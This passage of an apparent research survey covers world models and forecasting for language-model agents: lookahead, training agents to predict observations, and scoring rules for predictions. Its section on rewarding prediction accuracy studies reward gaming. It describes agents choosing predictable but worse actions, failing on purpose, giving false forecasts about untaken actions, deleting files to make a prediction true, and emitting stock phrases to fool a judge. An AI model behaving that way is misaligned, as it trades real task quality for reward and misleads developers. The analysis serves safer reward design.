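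Their own system, WorldEvolver, learns from the differences between predicted and real results, and shows the agent a prediction only when the world model is confident in it. Agents did better with it than without a world model in six of the eight combinations, including all four with Gemma. With GPT-5.4-mini, the gains and losses were all within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already infer many effects of its actions, so a simulator adds less.

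Two teams got very different results for Imagine-then-Plan when they tested it with GPT-5.4-mini on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with five attempts at each. Lu, Gao and colleagues measured a success rate of 81.3%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 38.8%. Their success rates for ReAct were nearly the same, at 48.5% and 49.3%, so lookahead appears to help greatly in one team's tests and do harm in the other's.

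Differences in the world models may explain some of the disagreement with the original results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their world model on recorded sessions, while Zhang and colleagues used the agent's own model without further training. In their tests, the Imagine-then-Plan prompt made predictions less accurate than a plain prompt because the model invented extra details.

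## Training agents to predict what their actions will do

Lookahead needs predictions from a world model every time the agent acts. Training can instead teach the agent itself to predict what its actions will do, using the observations from past sessions as the correct answers. The agent may then choose better actions even when it doesn't write out a prediction. Researchers have taken three main approaches.

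| Training route | What data goes in | Does the deployed agent write predictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict observations before any training as an agent | Recorded sessions, which can come from other agents | Only if it happens to, in its thinking trace |
| Add an observation loss to reinforcement learning | The agent's own attempts at tasks | Nothing requires it to |
| Write simulated futures in the thinking trace | Reasoning text built from real sessions | Yes, as part of its reasoning |

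The first two routes test whether learning to predict makes a better agent. They provide little evidence about requiring an agent to state a prediction before it acts, because the trained agent can act without one. The third route is relevant to that requirement, but it also changes the agent's training.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the source of the AgentWorldBench scores, the Qwen Team took the first route with an internal version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that had no earlier training in predicting environments. Each training example was a recorded session, cut off after one of the agent's actions. The model reasoned in a thinking trace and then wrote the next observation,

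$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

where *c* describes the environment and the other terms are the observations and actions so far. The pool held about 92,000 sessions from seven kinds of environment and supplied one example per session. A judge model's ratings made up 90% of the reward, and automatic checks made up the rest.

A simpler method is to train the model to reproduce recorded observations token by token. According to *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), this prioritizes exact wording over meaning, which is one reason to use reinforcement learning instead.

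The model made no tool calls during this training. The Qwen Team then tested it as an agent without training it any further.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (filling tables from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 62.3 | 71.3 |
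| Claw-Eval (general agent tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (general agent tasks) | 39.8 | 49.4 |

The Qwen Team counts the last three benchmarks as outside the training domains, although the training included tool calls, which are close to function calls. Within BFCL v4, the score rose by 15.5 points on web search and 13.1 on tasks with several turns, but by only about 2 on isolated function calls. This would make sense if the training taught the model how one step affects the next, but the isolated calls also had less room for improvement.

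One Terminal-Bench task shows how a better prediction might help. The agent had to set up a mail server so that messages to a mailing list's sign-up address reached Mailman, the program that manages the list. Both versions of the model added a rule to route mail for that address to Mailman, but Postfix, the program that receives the mail, still rejected the address as an unknown user.

Before training, the model predicted that Postfix would apply the routing rule first and check the recipient afterwards, so the rule would be enough. It tried one routing setting after another until it ran out of time. After training, the model predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first and reject the message without applying the rule. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and passed all the tests.

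The Qwen Team also looked for turns on Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the thinking trace contained an explicit prediction of the environment's response. The accuracy of these predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

### Whether better predictions caused the gains

The Qwen Team concludes that the agent improved because it had become better at predicting before acting. The mail server example fits this explanation, but both models had already seen the rejection when they made their predictions. The difference was that one knew the order in which Postfix does its checks. That knowledge could lead an agent to the right setting whether or not it wrote a prediction.

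The accuracy figures cover only turns with an explicit prediction, so they do not measure how well the model anticipated results on other turns. The two versions also took different actions, so they had different responses to predict. An agent stuck on an error, as the first version was, keeps getting responses it does not understand. If both versions predicted 95% of routine responses and 50% of puzzling ones correctly, an increase in the share of routine responses from 44% to 63% would raise accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% without any improvement in prediction. In that case, the higher accuracy would be a result of the agent's success rather than its cause.

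The benchmark gains have a similar problem, because they are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning. A control model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on another long reasoning task would show how much of the gain came from predicting environments. The released version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, close to the 64.9 and 49.4 that the internal version reached after learning to predict. Other kinds of training may therefore produce much of the same improvement.

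The Qwen Team also did not alter any predictions to test whether the agent acted on them. If someone replaced the correct prediction about Postfix with the wrong one and the agent went back to changing routing settings, that would show that the prediction drove the action. Without such a test, the results show that prediction training coincided with better performance, but not that the stated predictions caused the improvement.

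### Adding an observation loss to reinforcement learning

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a better control by comparing two agents that were both trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The standard method, GRPO, has an agent attempt each task several times and makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from them, which wastes the error messages, file listings and test results they contain.

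ECHO adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\mathcal{O}'$ is the set of tokens that the terminal printed in response to commands, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ is the total length of the observations. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}$ is small when the model gives a high probability to what the terminal printed. The weight λ was 0.05. The model already processes the terminal's tokens during training, so ECHO needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation.

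Shrivastava and colleagues trained three models on 8,770 terminal tasks. One model, OT-SFT, is a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 100 tasks held out from the training set.

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GRPO | Terminal-Bench 2.0, ECHO | Held-out tasks, GRPO | Held-out tasks, ECHO |
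|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.70 | 5.17 | 54.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.17 | 10.79 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| OT-SFT | 7.64 | 7.87 | 63.5 | 73.1 |

ECHO roughly doubled the Terminal-Bench successes of the two models that hadn't been trained on expert demonstrations, but both started very low. In 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23, and Qwen3-14B from 23 to 48. OT-SFT, which had been trained on demonstrations, gained only one success, possibly because it had already learned from them much of what ECHO teaches about terminals. The gains on the held-out tasks were more consistent, at 5 to 10 points.

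ECHO also made the models better at predicting terminal output in sessions recorded from another model, Qwen3-32B. On the held-out tasks, the average probability (geometric mean) Qwen3-14B gave each correct token rose from about 0.79 to 0.93. On a less familiar set of tasks, it rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

GRPO alone hardly changed these probabilities, even though it raised Qwen3-8B's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. An agent can therefore improve a lot without predicting observations much better. OT-SFT's predictions also improved under ECHO, but its Terminal-Bench score barely changed, so better prediction does not guarantee better performance on hard tasks.

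To isolate the effect of learning to predict, Shrivastava and colleagues took a model trained with ECHO, removed the reward and continued training with the observation loss alone. Success rose by up to 3.8 points on the held-out tasks, 10.0 on tasks that involved writing Python scripts and 5.2 on other terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a fourth set. The gains come from the best point in each run, so they look somewhat larger than they would be in practice. For the three less familiar sets, the researchers kept only attempts with valid tool calls. The training never marked an action as good or bad, so learning to predict must have changed which actions the model chose.

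An outside trial had more mixed results. Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes training agents to write programs in Forth, an uncommon programming language. With the model GLM-4.5-Air and a weight of 0.05, performance on Forth began to collapse after about 50 steps. With a weight of 0.005, the agent did better on test problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, until its score dropped suddenly after about 500 steps. (The two teams scale the loss differently, so their weights are not directly comparable.)

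A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved more of the harder Forth problems when it had also learned to predict observations. One run whose observations included documentation pages collapsed after about 600 steps, while a matching run with only program output did not. Prime Intellect suspects that agents memorise observations when they see the same tasks many times.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PaW, a method that tries to avoid learning useless details. PaW applies the observation loss only after actions the agent was uncertain about, and reduces the weight of the loss as the agent gets better at a task. It also replaces the usual loss for a token, −log *p*, with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For example, if a shopping page shows a random product number that the model gave a probability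 of 0.01, the usual loss pushes the model to learn it with a strength of 0.99 out of a possible 1, while PaW's loss pushes with a strength of about 0.01.

PaW raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a stronger reinforcement learning method, the gains shrank to 1.0 and 2.9 points. On question answering with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 or 3.0 points, depending on the method. The deployed agent makes no extra predictions and needs no more compute to run.

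### Writing simulated futures in the thinking trace

An agent can also learn to describe possible futures as part of its reasoning. The difficulty is to get training examples in which those futures are correct. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dyna-Mind*, built them from real experience in four steps:

1. From the current state, a model tries several sequences of actions in the real environment.
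2. Another model rates how promising each sequence looks.
3. A third model summarises what happened in each and combines the summaries into one piece of reasoning, which ends by choosing an action.
4. The agent learns to write this reasoning itself, without trying the actions first.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The agent writes a plan and the results it expects, the system carries out the plan, and the agent revises its reasoning based on what happened. It then learns to produce the revised reasoning directly.

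The table shows the results on the standard ALFWorld test set, all with Qwen2.5-7B. The simulation score, from 0 to 1, is a judge model's rating of how well the outcomes predicted in the agent's reasoning matched the real ones.

| Training | Success rate | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 59.4 | 0.34 |
| Imitate reasoning built from real futures | 78.9 | 0.37 |
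| The same, then GRPO | 87.0 | 0.38 |
| The same, then Dyna-Mind's second stage | 92.5 | 0.43 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the higher success to better simulation. Yet learning from real futures instead of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised success by nearly 20 points and the simulation score by only 0.03. Both training sets had the same number of sessions, all successful, so those factors don't explain the gain. But the reasoning based on real futures was much shorter, and its actions came from a search that had tried the alternatives. The agent may have learned which actions tend to work without learning much about their effects.

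Within each method, attempts with more accurate simulations succeeded more often. Differences in task difficulty could also produce this pattern, since easy tasks are easier both to predict and to solve.

*Internalizing the Future* warns, based on experiments, that a model can learn the format of foresight without learning to predict well. Before each action, the paper's agent writes the steps it expects, a few keywords, an assessment of its plan and its confidence of success as a percentage. The researchers first tried teaching this format to a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary agent sessions. Its forecasts were plausible but often wrong, a failure the researchers call the format-capability gap.

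To close the gap, they added forecasts to the agent sessions used in an earlier and much larger training stage. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote these forecasts after seeing how each session continued, but was instructed not to reveal specific facts from later in the session. The next table compares early training with and without written forecasts. Scores are averages over seven question-answering tests that use a search engine.

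| Early training | No forecasts, before RL | Forecasts, before RL | No forecasts, after RL | Forecasts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 38.2 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Sessions with added forecasts | 39.9 | 41.8 | 45.2 | 49.1 |

After reinforcement learning (RL), writing forecasts added 0.9 points for the model with ordinary early training and 3.9 points for the one that had learned from forecasts. When neither model wrote forecasts, the one that had learned from them scored 0.9 points lower than the other. In these tests, the agent needed both the ability to predict and the habit of writing predictions. A final version, which was also rewarded for accurate forecasts, scored 50.6.

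These differences are small, and those on competition mathematics were even smaller. Both models trained on ordinary sessions averaged 28.0 there, and the model that had learned from forecasts and wrote them averaged 28.4. The format-only agent also did slightly better after reinforcement learning than the agent without forecasts, so the empty format did no lasting damage to its score.

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests the effect of altering an agent's predictions, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not. The agent, called Agima, plans several moves in a visual game and generates a picture of the expected result after each one. The researchers replaced these pictures during planning and measured how often the agent succeeded when it saw the real game only once every five moves.

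| Pictures the agent received | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Blank images | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| The latest real image, repeated | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The true results | 43 | 81 | 69 | 47 |

Agima clearly used what the pictures showed, and more accurate pictures would have helped it a lot in three of the four games. Part of the drop with blank pictures comes from breaking a format the agent had learned to rely on. In the maze, a separate agent trained without pictures succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 8% for Agima with blank ones.

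The benefit also depends on how often the agent sees the real game. Agima succeeded 84% of the time in Pacman when it saw a real image after every move, and 37% when it relied on its own predictions between real images. Predicted observations are therefore most useful when an agent must choose several actions before it gets feedback.

### Practising in a predicted environment

A world model can also replace the environment while an agent learns. The agent acts, the world model generates the next observation, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. The agent itself does not learn to predict observations, and it does not write predictions when deployed.

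The Qwen Team used its larger world model in this way to train a search agent in fictional worlds. Because the facts were invented, the agent could not answer from memory and had to search. The simulated search results also left out details so that the agent would have to open pages to find them. After 60 training steps, its score on WideSearch, which uses the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained on a live search engine for the same number of steps scored 45.6. The agent trained in simulation opened more pages per task than before training, while the one trained on the live engine opened fewer.

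After training in an unguided simulator, the success of an agent that uses software tools fell slightly on the Tool Decathlon benchmark, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the simulator was given a summary of the hidden state and told to introduce errors and incomplete replies, success rose to 36.1%. The accuracy and design of the simulated environment therefore matter more than the amount of practice it allows.

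### Using predictions in training or at run time

Few experiments compare what an agent gains by learning from predictions with what it gains by using them when it acts. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld. The agent used lookahead with four candidate actions and a separately trained world model. The scorer was a critic, a model that estimates the chance of eventual success from a given situation.

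| How the agent acts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9 |
| The critic picks, using predicted observations | 66.4 |
| The critic picks, using real observations | 70.4 |
| The agent acts alone after training on the critic's picks | 65.3 |

The last row comes from an agent that played 500 training games and then learned to prefer the actions that the critic had picked from predicted observations. It had no world model or critic when tested, yet it did almost as well as the agent that consulted both at every step. Before this training, it succeeded 57.1% of the time on its own. Training on majority votes instead left it at 56.9%, so the improvement came from the predicted consequences rather than extra training.

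Gao and colleagues then used this throughout training, updating the world model and the critic as the agent improved. The success rate rose from 63.5% with standard reinforcement learning to 87.5% on ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on ScienceWorld, with a similar number of real actions.

For familiar kinds of tasks, training may therefore provide most of the benefit of lookahead without the agent having to look ahead at every step. This is less likely to work when the outcome depends on facts specific to the current situation. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the world model exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Even an agent that has learned very well what the delete command does still has to look inside an unfamiliar folder before deleting it.

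## What happens when an agent is rewarded for accurate predictions

If accurate predictions help an agent, there is a reason to reward them during training, and *WMLLM* bases 20% of the agent's reward on them. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent chooses the action whose result it predicts, so it can raise its accuracy by choosing actions with predictable results.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

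A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Let $S(p, q)$ be the average score of a forecaster who reports *p* and believes *q*. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, explain, the rule is proper if

$$S(q, q) \ge S(p, q)$$

for every *p* and *q*, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

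The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their actual belief. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. Using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty would reward exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

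Even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of $q(1-q)$, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can reduce this penalty by choosing an action whose result is nearly certain.

### How a mixed reward can favour the worse action

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. A workaround always scores 0.6 out of 1. Rewriting the faulty code scores 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.7 and is better for the task. The agent predicts its score before acting and receives the reward

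$$R = (1-\alpha)\,T + \alpha A,$$

where *T* is the task score, *A* is one minus the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores, and α is the weight on accuracy.

The agent can predict the workaround's score exactly, so *A* is 1. Its best prediction for the rewrite is 0.7, which gives an average accuracy of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The expected rewards are

$$\text{workaround: } 0.6(1-\alpha) + \alpha = 0.6 + 0.4\alpha,$$
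$$\text{rewrite: } 0.7(1-\alpha) + 0.79\alpha = 0.7 + 0.09\alpha.$$

The workaround earns more when 0.31α is greater than 0.1, which means when α is above about 0.32.

| Weight on accuracy (α) | Workaround | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 0.718 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.745 |

The agent predicts honestly in every row. A developer who tracked only prediction accuracy would see it rise from 0.79 to 1 and miss the drop in average task score from 0.7 to 0.6.

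For scores between 0 and 1, uncertainty can lower an honest forecaster's accuracy by at most 0.25, so the agent will accept a drop of at most α / (4(1 − α)) in its expected task score. That limit is about 0.06 when α is 0.2 and 0.25 when α is 0.5.

### Tasks that either succeed or fail

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, considered a similar worry about models that answer questions. A model might give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and collect a perfect calibration score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the reward

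$$y - (m - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* honestly, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The likeliest answer therefore always earns the most.

The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. But if it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 for an answer certain to be wrong.

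In the experiments, the calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On questions that require combining several facts, the model trained with it answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for right answers. Its calibration error was 0.03, while the other model's was 0.37.

The proof does not extend to tasks with partial credit, where an agent may have a safe, middling option. With the same formula, the workaround would earn 0.6 and the rewrite 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. An agent has no such option when a task can only succeed or fail, because the only certain results are then complete success and complete failure.

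Even then, too much weight on accuracy can give an agent more reward for failing on purpose than for trying. If α is 0.6, an agent that predicts failure and then deliberately fails earns 0.6, while an attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.594 on average.

### Paying in proportion to the result

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies the general problem, in which an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a decision maker follows the recommendation. Suppose the best action makes ten outcomes equally likely, while a poor action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a Brier-type rule where higher scores are better, the expert's expected score is 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the poor one.

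They proved that no scoring rule can fully solve this. If a rule always makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward the expert only for predicting the expected value of that action's outcome to the decision maker. A reward for predicting anything else, such as how much the result might vary, would favour actions where that is easy to predict.

The rules that work give the expert a share in the result. In a simple version, an expert who predicts an average score *m* receives $my - m^2/2$ when the action scores *y*. If the true average is μ, the expected reward is highest when *m* = μ, where it equals μ²/2. The expert therefore does best by recommending the action with the highest average and predicting that average honestly. In the coding example, the expected reward for an honest prediction is 0.18 for the workaround and 0.245 for the rewrite.

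When *y* can only be 0 or 1, Damani and colleagues' reward is exactly twice this one, which is why it preserved the incentive to answer correctly. Replacing their formula with $2my - m^2$ would also preserve that incentive when answers can receive partial scores.

The drawback of such a rule is that it gives the developer less information. A developer could use it to get an honest estimate of how well a deletion will go on average, but not to reward a separate estimate of the chance that the deletion destroys the only copy of a database.

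### Forecasts for actions not taken

The problem remains even if a program chooses the action, as long as the choice depends on the agent's forecasts. Suppose the program picks the fix with the higher predicted score and rewards the agent only for accuracy. If the agent honestly forecasts 0.6 for the workaround and 0.7 for the rewrite, the program chooses the rewrite and the agent's expected accuracy is 0.79. If the agent instead forecasts 0.5 for the rewrite, the program chooses the workaround and the agent's accuracy is 1. The false forecast goes undetected because the rewrite is never tried.

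*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option and earn money by improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. Current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

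If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because it improved only the solar forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers worse, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no standard scoring rule makes honesty the single best policy.

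Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the program takes the fix with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other fix 10% of the time. With honest forecasts, the agent's expected total is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.79}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{0.1} = 1.79.$$

The chances cancel, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the choice. Forecasting 0.5 for the rewrite would lower the agent's expected accuracy on the rewrite to 0.75 and the total to 1.75.

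The drawback is that the program must sometimes take an action it expects to be worse. Lowering the probability of that action makes this less frequent but requires a larger correction. If the program takes the less promising action once in a thousand times, it must multiply the resulting score by 1,000, and such rare, huge rewards make training unstable. Even that rate may be too high if the action deletes a customer database.

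Other remedies avoid random choices but have their own requirements:

- *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable for every option. For example, a program can list the files that a delete command would match without running it. This works only if a suitable substitute exists, and a list of files does not show which ones somebody needs.
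- *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with experts who have a stake in the decision, and offsets what they would gain by misreporting. The decision maker has to know how large that stake is.
- *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) also lists zero-sum scores, which reward each of two forecasters for doing better than the other. An easily predicted action then helps neither, provided that they have the same information and do not cooperate.

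### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome because people act on it. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is *p*, the actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

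A forecast *p* is honest if it is still correct after publication, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and here *f* has three: 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast with the lowest penalty is 100%, which overstates the risk and makes a run almost certain. The rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest forecast of 10% to that of 90%, although forecasting 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and forecasting 90% probably ruins it.

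Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule gives a dishonest forecast the best expected score in some situations, even when an honest forecast exists and is unique. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

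With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the forecast's error as small as desired. But the incentive to be accurate then becomes very uneven. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can shift the true probability by up to half a point, and the designer tolerates an error of 0.01. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, the same small misreport lowers the agent's expected score about 360 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. They show that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem.

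With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

Agents can face the same problem when people act on their success forecasts. Suppose a person helps whenever an agent forecasts less than a 50% chance of success, and that it succeeds 80% of the time with help and 30% without. No forecast can then be honest, since any number below 50% leads to an 80% chance and any other number leads to 30%. (A fixed point always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, but here it jumps at 50%.)

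An agent can also act to make its prediction come true. If it predicted it would free 60 gigabytes of disk space and has freed only 55, it can improve its accuracy by deleting another 5 gigabytes of files that somebody may need.

One solution is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. The developer observes the outcomes that follow from the current forecast, adjusts the forecast to match them, and repeats. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this process reaches a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcomes that follow from it. In the bank example, a starting forecast just below 60% would fall to 10%, and one just above 60% would rise to 90%. Both final forecasts would be accurate, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

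### Evidence from trained agents

The reward formula implies a preference for predictable actions, but the published experiments on language model agents covered here did not test for this preference directly and did not show it.

The closest evidence comes from *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents that see images to solve puzzles, navigate rooms and control a robot arm. Besides the task reward, the agents earned a reward at each turn for accurately describing the current state and predicting the next one. A judge model usually assessed the accuracy. This reward and a method for assigning credit to individual turns together raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.82.

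Some agents learned to earn the accuracy reward easily by writing stock phrases that satisfied the judge, rather than by changing which actions they chose. In a puzzle set on a frozen lake, where the goal was to reach a gift, one agent late in training wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in different situations. Wang and colleagues reduced this kind of behaviour in another puzzle by penalising sentences that were both frequent and wrong.

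In *WMLLM*, reinforcement learning made the agent test more candidates per conversation, which Li and colleagues attribute to greater exploration. The agent doesn't seem to have retreated to safe choices, but the reward favoured risk-taking because it counted only the best step in each attempt. Such a reward can also favour overconfidence. Suppose the coding agent tries the rewrite twice, with a 70% chance of success each time, and its forecasts are scored with a squared penalty. If only the better score counts, its best forecast for each try is 91%, the chance that at least one succeeds.

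A direct test would be to train the same agent with several values of α on tasks where the safe and risky options are known, and check whether it switches to the safe option near the predicted value of α.

Developers can avoid the incentive by scoring predictions only for actions that are already fixed, as in the training methods that *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines. But the accuracy of the predictions may contribute little to the benefit of such training. On ALFWorld, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for predicting the true next observation raised its success rate from 11.5% to 37.3%. Rewarding it for matching observations from unrelated steps raised the rate to 34.6%, and rewarding it at random raised the rate to 30.4%.

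## Forecasting whether the whole task will succeed

A user deciding whether to delegate a task wants to know how likely the agent is to complete all of it. Research on these forecasts grew out of the simpler question of whether a language model can predict which questions it can answer.

### From single answers to long tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested in two ways whether a model can estimate its chance of being correct. First, a model answered a question, read its own answer and gave the probability that it was true. Second, they trained a model to estimate from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly. To get the training labels, they had the model answer each question 30 times and counted the correct answers.

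After training on trivia, their largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. On arithmetic, which it had not trained on, it ranked the problems even better (AUROC 0.93) but gave poor probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training reduced the Brier score to 0.042. On a story-completion test, the model trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to everything, and its AUROC was 0.61. Good calibration on one kind of task may therefore not carry over to another.

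In a long task, success also depends on what the agent finds and does along the way, so the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents on four scientific tasks, with five attempts for each configuration. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished some attempts within the time limit but not others, so even a perfect forecaster could not be certain which attempts would finish.

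In the experiments, an agent's later forecasts were often no better than its early ones, even though it had learned more about the task by then.

### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each repair, and a second agent built on the same model forecast whether it would succeed. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. After the attempt, it could also read the proposed repair. In a third condition, it was told to look for bugs in the repair before forecasting.

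| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after it | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
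| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Forecasting 50% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than any of the nine scores in the table. Most of the errors were overestimates of the chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the failures had a forecast of at least 70%, while only 11% of the successes had a forecast below 30%.

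For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after it. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

One possible explanation is that a plausible repair reassures the forecaster. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. After reading the repair, the forecaster found its logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the repair failed.

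Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the attempts on whether success was more likely than failure, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasts during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second agent read the record of each attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

| Model | Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
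|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
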